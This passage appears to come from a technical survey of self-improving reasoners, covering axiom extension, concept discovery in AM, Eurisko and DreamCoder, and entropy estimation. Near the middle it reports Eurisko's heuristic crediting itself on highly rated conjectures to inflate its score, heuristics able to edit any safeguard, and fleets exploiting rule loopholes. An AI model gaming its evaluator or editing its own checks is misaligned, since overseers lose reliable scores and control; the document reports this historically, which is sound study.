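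The history of inconsistent systems is more encouraging. Kleene and Rosser found the inconsistency in Church's logic within a few years, and Girard found his paradox only a year after Per Martin-Löf had proposed a theory with a type of all types. Neither result came from a blind search, and an agent that tries known paradoxes on a new axiom, as Girard did, can learn much more than one that spends the same time listing proofs. But the record contains only the contradictions that people found, so it cannot show how many others remain.

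Even if the agent knew that its new theory was consistent, it could trust only some of the theorems. If a consistent theory proves that a program never halts, then the program never halts. Otherwise, the theory could also prove that the program halts, by tracing its finite run, and would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it doesn't. For example, if T is consistent, then so is T with the false axiom "T is inconsistent", and this theory proves that a search for a contradiction in T will halt.

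A long search that finds no contradictions therefore supports only the limited kind of trust that Fallenstein's series of theories gave an agent in its successors. The agent could trust proofs about the range of forecasts, but not proofs that a button would eventually be pressed. If an agent is 99.9% sure that its theory is consistent, it can be at least that sure of a proof of the first kind.

### Whether a reasoner needs outside data at all

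Some critics argue that an AI cannot learn to solve harder mathematical problems without data from outside. The Kolmogorov complexity of a closed, deterministic system stays almost constant, growing by at most roughly the number of bits needed to specify how long it has run. But a program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to some size must have a complexity of at least about that size.

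Yudkowsky rejects this inference in *Complexity and Intelligence*. High complexity is necessary for solving the halting problem up to a large size, but it is not sufficient. An agent that stored a large number of random bits would become more complex without learning any mathematics. The bound is also far above what we should expect a real solver to achieve. Yudkowsky writes that he would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem even for all machines with up to 50 states.

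He then asks what mathematics a reasoner could learn from its senses that it could not learn by thinking alone. With unlimited memory, a reasoner without any input could simulate every experience it might have within a given number of steps, along with its own reactions. So if it would recognise a proof written in the sky, it could also find that proof without looking. Experience could add more if a light in the sky flashed correct answers about which programs halt. But the reasoner could not tell that the answers were correct unless its makers had already built it to trust the light, and a computable universe contains no light that correctly answers all such questions.

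This defeats the critics' argument but depends on unlimited memory. Ten minutes of sensor readings allow 256¹⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴, so the sensor agent cannot imagine all its experiences in advance. If another machine sends it a proof, the agent may learn a theorem it would never have found, and it can check the proof with its existing axioms. A bounded reasoner can therefore learn a good deal of mathematics from the world without strengthening its theory.

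Yudkowsky traces trust in the axioms to induction. He imagines a vast civilisation inside a simulation generated by a 400-bit program. Its first thinkers accept arithmetic because it has never produced a contradiction. They expect the pattern to continue because natural selection, which keeps what works, gave them minds that generalise from experience. Yudkowsky doubts that people in our universe can do better. On this view, experience can justify an axiom as it justifies other generalisations, but this justification is weaker than the proof a Gödel machine requires.

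### Making new axioms out of failed proofs

A Gödel machine ignores a rewrite if it cannot prove that the rewrite is useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would use its failed proofs to construct stronger theories.

1. The agent tries to prove or refute a statement x and reduces it to simpler statements that it cannot settle. For example, it might prove that x is true exactly when b₁ and b₂ are both true.
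2. It picks one of these, b, and constructs two possible successors. One adds b as an axiom, and the other adds "not b". Both keep a record of the steps that the agent managed to prove.
3. A selection rule narrows down the candidates, and the agent adopts one that remains.

If x is undecidable in the old theory, at least one of the simpler statements must be undecidable too, because otherwise the agent could settle x by settling them all. But after a finite search, the agent cannot always tell an undecidable statement from one whose proof it has not found yet.

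| Status of b in the old theory | Result of adding b | Result of adding "not b" |
|---|---|---|
| provable, but not yet proved | a shortcut that adds no new theorems | an inconsistent theory |
| refutable, but not yet refuted | an inconsistent theory | a shortcut that adds no new theorems |
| undecidable | a consistent, stronger theory | a consistent, stronger theory |

Hegelich and colleagues accept that the method is fallible, since the old theory cannot prove that a stronger successor is consistent. They suggest exploring several candidates in parallel, so that a contradiction in one does not affect the others.

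This would remove inconsistent theories but not false ones. Suppose b is "p never halts" and the old theory cannot decide it. Then p never halts, because if it did, the theory could have verified that. The successor that adds "p halts" is still consistent, so the agent will never find a contradiction in it. Observation will not expose the mistake either, since the agent can always expect p to halt later. The selection rule would have to reject this successor on other grounds, which Hegelich and colleagues do not specify. They say only that the rule may compare candidates, examine their consequences or apply the agent's purposes.

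Their main theorem is that no fixed, closed system can produce an endless series of such extensions if each new theory contains some information that no program could compute from the earlier ones. Under that assumption, the complexity of the whole history grows by at least c bits per step, for some fixed c above zero. But a fixed program without outside input can generate its history up to step n from its own description and the number n, so the history's complexity can exceed the program's length by only about 2 log₂ n bits. If the program is a million bits long and each step adds one bit, these bounds conflict after little more than a million steps.

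The theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains most of its conclusion, because it comes close to saying that no program can generate the series. Hegelich and colleagues conclude that either real systems do not meet the assumption or the new information comes from outside them. Communication between a fixed number of agents does not help if the group as a whole is closed. Hegelich and colleagues therefore turn to a lasting external memory and to agents that pick up different signals from the world. The memory can stop the group from repeating itself, but only the signals can supply information that a fixed program could not have generated.

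Information of this kind need not make the axioms any better. An agent could choose between b and "not b" by tossing a coin. For undecidable statements, the tosses would supply about one new bit per extension. This is enough to satisfy a weaker form of the assumption, and the theorem still holds under that weaker form. About half of the axioms chosen this way would be false.

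## How can a reasoner find new types that are worth having?

The sensor agent can use its existing types to define endless new ones, such as the even numbers, the multiples of seven or the numbers whose digits add up to ten. Each definition is a conservative extension, so it cannot make the agent's logic inconsistent, but almost all of the new types are useless. The agent needs a way to measure what a type is worth and a way to find good candidates without trying them all.

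### Paying for a definition

The usual measure adds up two costs in bits:

total = L(language) + L(data | language)

A new definition is worth having if it lowers the sum of two lengths. The first is the length of the definitions that make up the language. The second is the length of the data, or of the programs that solve the agent's tasks, when written in that language.

Suppose an 8-symbol fragment appears 20 times in the agent's programs, which takes 160 symbols. If the agent names the fragment, the definition takes 9 symbols, one for the name and eight for the content. Each use then takes 1 symbol, so the total is 9 + 20 = 29. If the fragment appeared only once, naming it would increase the total from 8 symbols to 10. Naming an 8-symbol fragment saves symbols if it appears at least twice, while a 2-symbol fragment must appear at least four times.

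The same sum works for types. If the definition of "even number from 0 to 254" takes 40 bits and saves one bit per even reading, it reduces the two-part total after more than 40 even readings. The type "a reading" takes very few bits to define, but the agent would reject an edit that applied it to every message because the total wouldn't fall. The second term has to cover the original data, so the agent would still need 8 bits per message to record which number arrived.

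Counting symbols leaves out the extra bits that a new name can add to every other symbol. With 10 equally likely symbols, each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. An eleventh symbol raises this to 3.46. In the example, the new name shortens the fragment by about 430 bits but adds 0.14 bits to every other symbol the agent writes. If the rest of its programs contain more than about 3,100 symbols, the name makes the total longer. The agent can avoid most of this increase by giving common symbols shorter codes, but it must then estimate how likely each symbol is, so the value of a new type depends partly on the agent's entropy estimator.

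### What a new definition does to search

A definition can also help the agent find solutions that it could already express in its old language but might never have found. Suppose the agent builds programs from 10 basic operations, called primitives, and the solution to a task takes 8 steps, so there are 10⁸ programs of that length. If adding the definition as an eleventh primitive cuts the solution to 3 steps, there are only 11³ = 1,331 programs to try. At a thousand programs per second, the search takes about a second instead of 28 hours.

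A task that the new primitive does not help still takes 8 steps, but there are now 11⁸ programs of that length, or about 214 million, so the search takes about 2.1 times as long. If all the agent's tasks used to take 8 steps, the new primitive would have to help more than half of them to reduce the total search time. Adding ten useless definitions would make every 8-step search 256 times as long.

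The agent can limit how much a new primitive slows its search by trying likely programs first. Suppose it gives the new primitive a 1% chance at each step and divides the rest equally among the old ones. An 8-step task that the primitive does not help then takes about 8% longer. A 3-step solution that uses the primitive once is still among roughly the first ten thousand programs. On these figures, the primitive is worth adding if it helps at least about one task in thirteen.

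These sums require the agent to know which tasks it will face. Davis, writing about human cognition, points out that a bounded agent with many possible tasks cannot optimise for each one separately. In practice, the agent has to judge a new type by past tasks and assume that future tasks will be similar.

### AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM began with 115 concepts and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to try and judging the results. It enlarged its vocabulary by defining new objects and operators (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*).

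AM defined each concept, much like a refinement type, by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example. It made new concepts by editing these programs. For example, the test for a set of sets checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" to get a test for lists of lists.

AM reached the concept of number in this way:

1. It looked for examples of equal collections and found few, so it loosened the test for equality. The result was a test for having the same length.
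2. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a function that would turn any two lists of the same length into equal lists. It found one that replaces every element with the symbol T.
3. This function turns every list into a row of Ts. Lenat named these rows "numbers".
4. AM restricted its existing operations to these rows, which gave it addition and multiplication.
5. It found that some factorisations are pairs, and from this it defined the prime numbers. It then restricted addition to primes and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

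After this, AM slowed down. Its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to such long programs seldom produced anything useful. Lenat first thought AM lacked heuristics for the new fields it had opened up, so he built a successor, Eurisko, which treated heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could edit.

For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the results improved as he divided these parts among many "slots", named fields with a specific purpose. One slot might hold only the conditions for a quick test of relevance, and another only the instructions for printing. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce useful heuristics again.

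Eurisko could also add slots to its own language. While it was designing computer chips, the slot for a device's parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. A heuristic for overfull slots split it into separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, though none was both powerful and specific to mathematics, and seven were new kinds of slot.

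Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat helped by reviewing the program's results after about every 12 hours of running, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

Lenat acknowledges that Eurisko mostly found loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. New concepts that score well in a simulation may describe only the simulation. Lenat similarly says that a discovery program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator might find Newton's laws but could not find Einstein's.

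### Why AM worked, and why it stopped

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) revised Lenat's first explanation, putting less weight on missing heuristics and more on the language in which AM wrote its concepts. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so a small change to a short Lisp program often yields another meaningful piece of mathematics. AM was in effect searching among short Lisp programs, and many useful concepts happened to be there. Heuristics have no such natural fit with Lisp, so Lenat had to build a language for them.

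On this account, AM did well while useful concepts had short descriptions in its language. It needed new types once the descriptions grew long.

Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT under the name Cyrano, thought this account was incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he observes that AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting concepts, and that its definition of the divisors of a number was only five edits away. An exhaustive search would have found both. In his view, AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes, because these gave it a vocabulary that made later discoveries easy to find and recognise as interesting.

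Haase blames part of AM's decline on CANONIZE, which worked only once. Lenat had built in the few ways of grouping lists that it recognised, and its output, a row of identical symbols, had no structure for it to work on again. In a second paper, *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase concludes that a program must be able to use its new concepts as inputs to the process that created them.

Cyrano was designed to meet this requirement by making every new concept either a type or a mapping between types. Given the relation "has the same size as", it would create a type for each size, such as the type of all lists with five elements. Existing operations would carry over to the new types, so joining two lists would become adding two numbers. Cyrano could then group the new types, for example to arrive at arithmetic with remainders.

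Haase also suggested weeding out poor types by requiring that a type have both examples and non-examples, since a type that covers nearly everything gives little information. The sensor agent's type "a reading" would fail this test. When he wrote the paper, Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how well such tests worked.

None of these explanations had much experimental support. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find the causes of its successes and failures. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) judges that AM and Eurisko still came closest to the open-ended learning AI researchers wanted. He considers the growing search a general problem, because every structure a program builds gives it more ways to continue. But he infers that some technique can keep the search manageable as complexity grows, because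 evolution would otherwise have stalled at single-celled life.

### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) combines the two-part criterion with a learned guide for the search. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, each specified by a few examples. It then repeats three phases.

1. **Solving.** The system looks for a program that solves each task. It tries programs in order of the probability that a neural network gives them, and it keeps up to five solutions per task.
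2. **Compressing.** It looks for patterns that recur across the solutions and turns the most useful ones into new functions.
3. **Training.** It trains the network to predict solutions from tasks. Half of the training tasks are real, and the system generates the other half by running random programs in its current language.

In the compression phase, the system looks for the library of functions, L, that minimises

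−log₂ P(L) + Σ −log₂ [P(x | ρ) P(ρ | L)].

The sum runs over the tasks x, and ρ is a program that solves x. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the library. When a task has exact answers, P(x | ρ) is 1 for a correct program, so its term in the sum is the length of the solution in bits.

Two programs can share an idea without sharing any code. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts one from every number. The system therefore considers equivalent ways of writing each program. In this example there are about 10¹⁴, which it stores in a structure with a million nodes. It finds that both programs can be written using "map", a function that applies an operation to every element of a list.

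In one experiment, the system learned list processing from 109 training tasks. It added about 20 functions, many of them built on earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the whole list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the original language. The system found it in less than ten minutes, whereas Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years.

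The system also improved on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of them before training and 79.6% after. With the hour and eight processors per problem that the competition allowed, the trained system solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the competition's best entry.

Ellis and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing either the neural network or the ability to add functions. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all of those that involved drawing pictures or building block towers, while no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60%. Adding whole solutions to the language without compressing them also did worse. This is expected under the two-part criterion, because a complete solution to one task is seldom useful in another but still widens every search.

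Ellis and colleagues explain the results with a rough formula in which the difficulty of a search is its breadth raised to the power of its depth. New functions reduce the depth but increase the breadth. The network reduces the effective breadth by lowering the entropy of each choice. For example, ten equally likely options carry 3.3 bits of entropy. If the network can lower this to 1 bit, the system effectively has two options per step, and an 8-step solution lies among about 256 likely programs instead of 10⁸.

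DreamCoder therefore improves its language and its probability estimates together. A richer language produces more varied training tasks for the network. As the network improves, it solves more tasks, which gives the compression phase more solutions to work with. Versions with a network also ended up with deeper libraries, with more layers of functions built on other functions.

The system can learn a lot from a few basic operations. Ellis and colleagues gave it arithmetic, a few operations on lists, and numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight rounds, it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It first built the operations of vector algebra, and then a general pattern for inverse-square laws that it used for both gravity and electric force. In another experiment, it began with a few primitives from the Lisp of 1959 and an operator for general recursion.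 It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, but this took five days on 64 processors.

DreamCoder's language has types, but its general recursion operator makes them inconsistent as a logic. This is harmless because DreamCoder tests its programs on examples and never treats them as proofs. An agent that used one language for both programs and proofs would have to keep such an operator out of its proofs.

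Every function the system adds also abbreviates something the original language could already express. Ellis and colleagues built in the basic types and control structures, and they regard this as a strength because learning everything from scratch takes so much data or computation. A similar sensor agent could find the even numbers if it began with arithmetic. It could arrive at a type for temperatures only if its designers had supplied the means to express units.

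### Larger libraries and language models

Later systems made compression faster and added language models. Stitch (2023) builds candidate functions from the top down and discards whole families of them that cannot compress the programs well enough. In its developers' tests, it ran thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's compression phase. LILO, released later that year, has a language model write programs, uses Stitch to compress them, and then has the model name and describe each new function. The descriptions help the model use the functions in later tasks.

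A system's library can grow without gaining useful abstractions. In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems in which language models build libraries for solving mathematical problems. They found that the systems hardly ever reused a function. The improved scores seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. Like the fragment that appears only once, a function that is never reused takes more space to name than it saves.

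### An agent inside its own type system

A 2026 online forum post proposes giving a language-model agent control of the whole language in which it programs. The agent must operate within that language's type system and be able to edit the language. The software that runs the agent would be written in the same language, so an edit to the language would also change the agent.

The author expects this to help with several weaknesses of current programming agents. Every typed object in a program would have a unique tag, so the agent could edit that object without rewriting a file. To search a large program, the agent would send a question to its top-level object, which would pass it on to the objects below. A revised language could also let the agent list the outside libraries a program needs at the end. Programs usually list them at the top, so a model has to predict which ones it will use.

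The agent would run a benchmark to decide which edits to keep, and record a complaint whenever it lacked the information or tools for a task. It would then use the scores and complaints to revise the language, and run the benchmark again. Unlike DreamCoder's criterion, this one doesn't penalize a longer language. Unless the benchmark measured how much search the agent needed as well as whether it succeeded, the agent could keep adding features that each helped with one test problem.

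These benefits are predictions so far. The author had spent only a few hours on a prototype, which could handle a small fragment of HTML. The agent worked within the type system but could not yet edit it, and there was no benchmark. One reader thought editing was unnecessary. In the reader's simpler design, components communicate by messages. To change a program, the agent specifies a new type of message and another agent writes the code to handle it, so existing code stays the same.

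The author also suggests that each change to the language should come with a proof that it preserves safety, under some chosen definition. This is reasonable for a specific property, such as never reading memory that a program does not own. The agent would not have to prove that its whole logic is sound, so Löb's theorem would not rule this out. The agent would still need the benchmark to tell whether a safe edit is useful.

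The proposal does not specify what would check the proofs. If the checker is written in the language that the agent edits, a change to the language could alter what counts as a proof. The agent could use the old checker to verify the new one, but the limits on certifying a stronger logic would then apply. If the checker is outside the language, the agent can't edit it.

### The part that stays fixed

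Eurisko shows why designers might prefer a fixed evaluator. It rated every concept and heuristic from 0 to 1,000, and one of the first heuristics it created soon reached 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found the problem hard to prevent, because heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have edited any safeguard. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

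Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, the part that chose which tasks and heuristics to run, but its attempts always introduced bugs. Haase still thought such changes would eventually be necessary, because a search that suits a small vocabulary works worse as the vocabulary grows.

DreamCoder safely makes part of this change by retraining the network that guides its search. A bad network can only waste time, because the system still runs each program on the examples before accepting it. The examples, the test and the formula for description length all stay the same.

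None of these systems revises the logic it uses to evaluate its revisions. AM, Eurisko and DreamCoder evaluate new concepts by ratings, experiments or code length rather than with a logic. Milawa does replace its proof checker, but the new checker can accept only what its original logic can prove.

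## How can a reasoner tell that a new entropy estimator is better?

The sensor agent never sees the true distribution of its readings, so it cannot check an entropy estimate against the true entropy. It can instead compare two estimators by how many bits each needs to encode the same readings. The estimator with the shorter average code has probabilities closer to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence.

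### Code length as a score

An estimator that gives outcome x the probability q(x) needs log₂(1/q(x)) bits to encode it. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities p(x), the average code length is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)).

Writing 1/q(x) as 1/p(x) times p(x)/q(x) splits the logarithm in two:

H(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first term is the entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the extra bits per outcome caused by the estimator's wrong probabilities. D is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, setting z = q(x)/p(x) gives Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0, and D is the negative of the left-hand sum, converted to bits. It equals zero only when q matches p.

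The average code length is therefore never below the entropy. The entropy is the same for every estimator, so it cancels when the agent subtracts one average code length from another, leaving the difference between the two divergences.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.469 bits per flip.

| Model's probability of heads | Entropy the model reports | Average code length | Divergence |
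|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.677 | 0.208 |

The 0.99 model gives the lowest entropy estimate, but its code is longer than the 0.8 model's because it uses 6.6 bits to encode each tail. An agent that chose the estimator with the lowest estimate would pick the overconfident 0.99 model.

A finite sample gives only an approximate average. About 13 flips are enough for the 0.9 model's advantage over the 0.5 model to reach twice its standard error, but about 180 are needed against the 0.8 model because the advantage is smaller. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives a general margin of error. If a model's loss on any outcome is at most F bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average loss on N independent outcomes is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))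 of its cross-entropy. For a sensor model whose loss never exceeds 16 bits, a week of readings gives a 95% margin of about 0.22 bits. Reducing the margin to 0.02 bits takes more than two years of readings.

### Predicting before the outcome

These results require fresh data. An estimator that has memorised the past readings can give each one probability 1 and encode it in zero bits, and milder overfitting is easy to miss.

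A common way to estimate entropy is to put the observed frequency of each outcome into Shannon's formula. Two flips of the coin land the same way 82% of the time, and the formula then gives 0 bits. Otherwise it gives 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.18 bits, far below the true 0.469. The bias is always downwards, because the observed frequencies give the shortest code any model could give for that sample. A code based on the true probabilities is at least as long, and its average length per outcome is the entropy.

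The chance that two draws differ is a simpler measure of diversity than entropy. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that computing it from the frequencies in N draws, instead of the true probabilities, lowers it by exactly a fraction 1/N on average. The same substitution can lower entropy much further when there are many possible outcomes. After 16 readings, the entropy of the sensor agent's frequencies is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, even if all 128 even values are equally likely and the true entropy is 7 bits.

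Sequential scoring avoids this bias. The estimator assigns its probabilities before the outcome arrives, and it learns from the outcome only after the agent has recorded the loss in bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, for example, adds half a count to each side of a coin before working out the frequencies. Its probability of heads starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after one head and 5/6 after two. If the coin lands heads, heads, heads, tails, the losses are 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 3 bits, or 4.68 in all. Fitting the frequencies afterwards would give 3.25 bits. The difference comes from having to learn the coin's bias, and it grows so slowly that the extra loss per flip approaches zero over a long record.

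The total is the length of a real code. A receiver with the same rule could decode the first flip, update the rule, decode the second, and so on, so the estimator can't lower the total by using information the receiver lacks.

A new estimator might still save bits by luck. If the old estimator's probabilities were exactly right, the ratio q_new/q_old for the whole record would average at most 1. The chance that the new estimator saves k bits or more would then be at most 2⁻ᵏ, so luck would produce a 20-bit saving less than once in a million. An agent that tries 1,024 candidates on the same record has more chances to be lucky, so it should require a saving ten bits larger. Ten bits is also the number needed to name one candidate out of 1,024.

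The test data must also come from the world. If an agent short of readings tests a replacement estimator, R, on data generated by its current estimator, Q, then R cannot do better than Q on average. Zenil and colleagues point out that the average code length on such data is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), which is lowest when R equals Q.

### Why high entropy is harder to certify

The length of an estimator's code on fresh data gives the agent a reliable upper bound on the entropy but no lower bound, because a better estimator might find a pattern that this one missed.

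McAllester and Stratos prove that the problem affects every method. They consider any rule that takes N independent observations and returns a lower bound on the entropy. The rule may use how often outcomes repeat, and its bound must hold with high probability whatever the distribution. They show that its answer will almost always be at most log₂(2kN²) bits, where k is a number that sets the confidence level. The proof builds an impostor:

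1. Take a source with a vast number of possible outcomes. Keep the kN² most common ones with their probabilities.
2. Spread all the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² outcomes. The impostor has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most log₂(2kN²).
3. In N observations, the chance that any of the rarer outcomes appears twice is only about 1/(2k), for the real source and the impostor alike.
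4. If none of them appears twice, the two sources give the same patterns of repeats with the same probabilities, so the rule cannot tell them apart.
5. The rule must not overstate the impostor's entropy. It therefore has to give an equally low answer for the real source.

Suppose the sensor agent treats each day of 1,440 readings as one outcome. If the readings are independent and uniformly distributed over the even values, a day has 10,080 bits of entropy. With k = 100, the agent can certify at most about 25 of those bits from a year of observations. This statistical limit is in addition to the logical limit that Chaitin's theorem places on proving that particular strings are complex.

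Extra assumptions can supply the missing lower bound. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives two-sided intervals for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, when the agent knows how many values each variable can take. The required sample size grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of values. The agent can collect enough single readings, which have at most 256 values, but could never collect enough whole days. To extend the result from single readings to a whole day, it would have to assume that readings are independent, and the readings in a good pseudorandom stream look independent even though they are not.

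*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that no sample size is enough to estimate mutual information accurately for every continuous distribution. An estimator may converge for each distribution, but the number of observations it needs depends on the distribution, which the agent doesn't know, so the agent may have an accurate estimate without being able to tell. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) similarly concludes that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a sample size exponential in the mutual information.

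These limits matter when the agent wants to know how much a second sensor would help. That benefit, called mutual information, is the entropy of a reading minus its entropy given the second sensor. McAllester and Stratos estimate each term by its best code length and subtract. In a test on artificial data with about 153 bits of mutual information, this gave 150 bits, while the best of six methods designed to produce lower bounds gave 89. For pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other, the subtraction gave 55 bits. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled the pairs, it gave −2.6 bits, which is impossible for true mutual information. The difference between two upper estimates can be too high or too low, so the method is useful but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

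McAllester and Stratos add that proving a lower bound on entropy would mean proving that no superintelligent model could predict the data much better, so they are not surprised that such proofs are unattainable.

### Entropy for an observer with limited computing power

The agent has to choose among estimators it can run, and a definition of entropy for bounded observers fits that choice better than one that assumes unlimited computation. The agent may not need to know how well an unlimited predictor could do.

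One such definition is cryptographers' pseudoentropy, which depends on what efficient tests can detect. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed that a stream passes every efficient test for randomness exactly when no efficient predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. An agent that knows its data come from a secure generator with a secret seed can therefore conclude that no fast estimator will have an average loss much below one bit per bit of data. This lower bound rests on an assumption about the source, not on the data.

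Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the predictors an observer can use. Call this family V. The entropy of Y for that observer, given side information X, is the lowest average code length that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[log₂(1/f[x](y))].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity without the side information. The usable information in X about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible function, H_V becomes Shannon's entropy and the usable information becomes mutual information. If V contains only bell curves of a fixed width, H_V becomes the variance, apart from a constant. Enlarging V never raises the entropy.

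Suppose a second device sends the sensor agent an encrypted copy of each reading just before the reading arrives. The message carries 7 bits of Shannon information about a uniformly random even reading, but almost no usable information until the agent has the key. Xu and colleagues therefore describe computation as creating usable information, although it cannot create Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes processing as making existing information easier to use.

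Usable information is never negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require every predictor in V to have a counterpart that ignores the side information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can still be negative for a single outcome, when the predictor would have done better without the input, so an agent should not judge a new source of data by one forecast.

This definition partly avoids the asymmetry between upper and lower bounds. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough and the log loss of each prediction is bounded, a sample estimate of usable information is probably not much higher or lower than the true value. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The agent can then be confident that no member of V would predict much better than the one it found. The guarantee is weaker for rich families such as large neural networks. It also assumes that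 the agent finds the best member of V on the sample, and training usually finds only a good one.

Xu and colleagues tested usable information by trying to recover hidden structure with it. In simulations where a tree of dependencies linked up to 20 variables, their method made fewer mistakes than rival estimators of mutual information, and in one case it needed only about 100 samples. It also put 20 frames from videos of moving digits in the right order. When the digits moved deterministically, Shannon's mutual information was equal for every pair of frames, so it could not be used to order them. Usable information still worked for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

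In another of their experiments, they trained representations of personal data so that one kind of neural network could not recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Other kinds of network often still recovered it. Similarly, data that looks like noise with every predictor the sensor agent has tried may look quite regular with another kind.

### Separating structure from noise

A low code length does not reveal how much an estimator had to learn to achieve it. Finzi and colleagues define a second quantity for this, which they call epiplexity. Their time-bounded entropy is the average code length under P*, the program that gives the shortest total description within a time limit T. The length of P* itself is the epiplexity:

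S_T(X) = |P*|.

Uniform noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. For any polynomial-time observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator also has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The string "01" repeated a million times is low in both. Data with high epiplexity must have many regularities that the observer can find but no short, fast program captures. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Their evidence for larger amounts is experimental.

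They estimate epiplexity from sequential scores. As a neural network trains, its code length per item falls and then levels off. The area between this curve and its final level is roughly the number of bits of structure the network has learned. For the four coin flips above, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule used 4.68 bits as it learned. Its final probabilities would encode the same flips in 3.28 bits, so the estimate is 1.40 bits.

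This method is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper estimate from another. A more careful method trains a student network on examples drawn from a teacher network and adds up the divergence between the two at each step. The careful method is usually two to ten times slower. The simpler one typically gives figures several times larger, but both mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that neither method naturally gives what a network would need to learn from epiplexity directly, which is a signal for each batch that takes little compute.

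In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, they learned the answer quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which meant high entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide, and the models kept improving as they learned more about these shapes. The three rules are almost equally short, so the length of the rule that generates data is a poor guide to what a bounded observer can learn from the data.

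A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues showed that lower entropy does not always mean more useful learning. One model saw each game's moves followed by the final position, and another saw the final position first. The second task was harder, with both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the second model judged which side was ahead much more accurately than the first and solved chess puzzles equally well. Finzi and colleagues also found more epiplexity in ordinary text than in chess games, and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

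To choose between estimators on given data, the sensor agent should compare the total of program length and code length. It should not simply prefer the estimator with the most structure. When Finzi and colleagues gave models of rule 54 enough computing power, one that simulated the rule step by step suddenly beat the models that had learned many facts about the moving shapes. Total description length fell sharply, and epiplexity, their measure of structure, fell with it. They intend epiplexity for choosing data.

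### Estimators that search for programs

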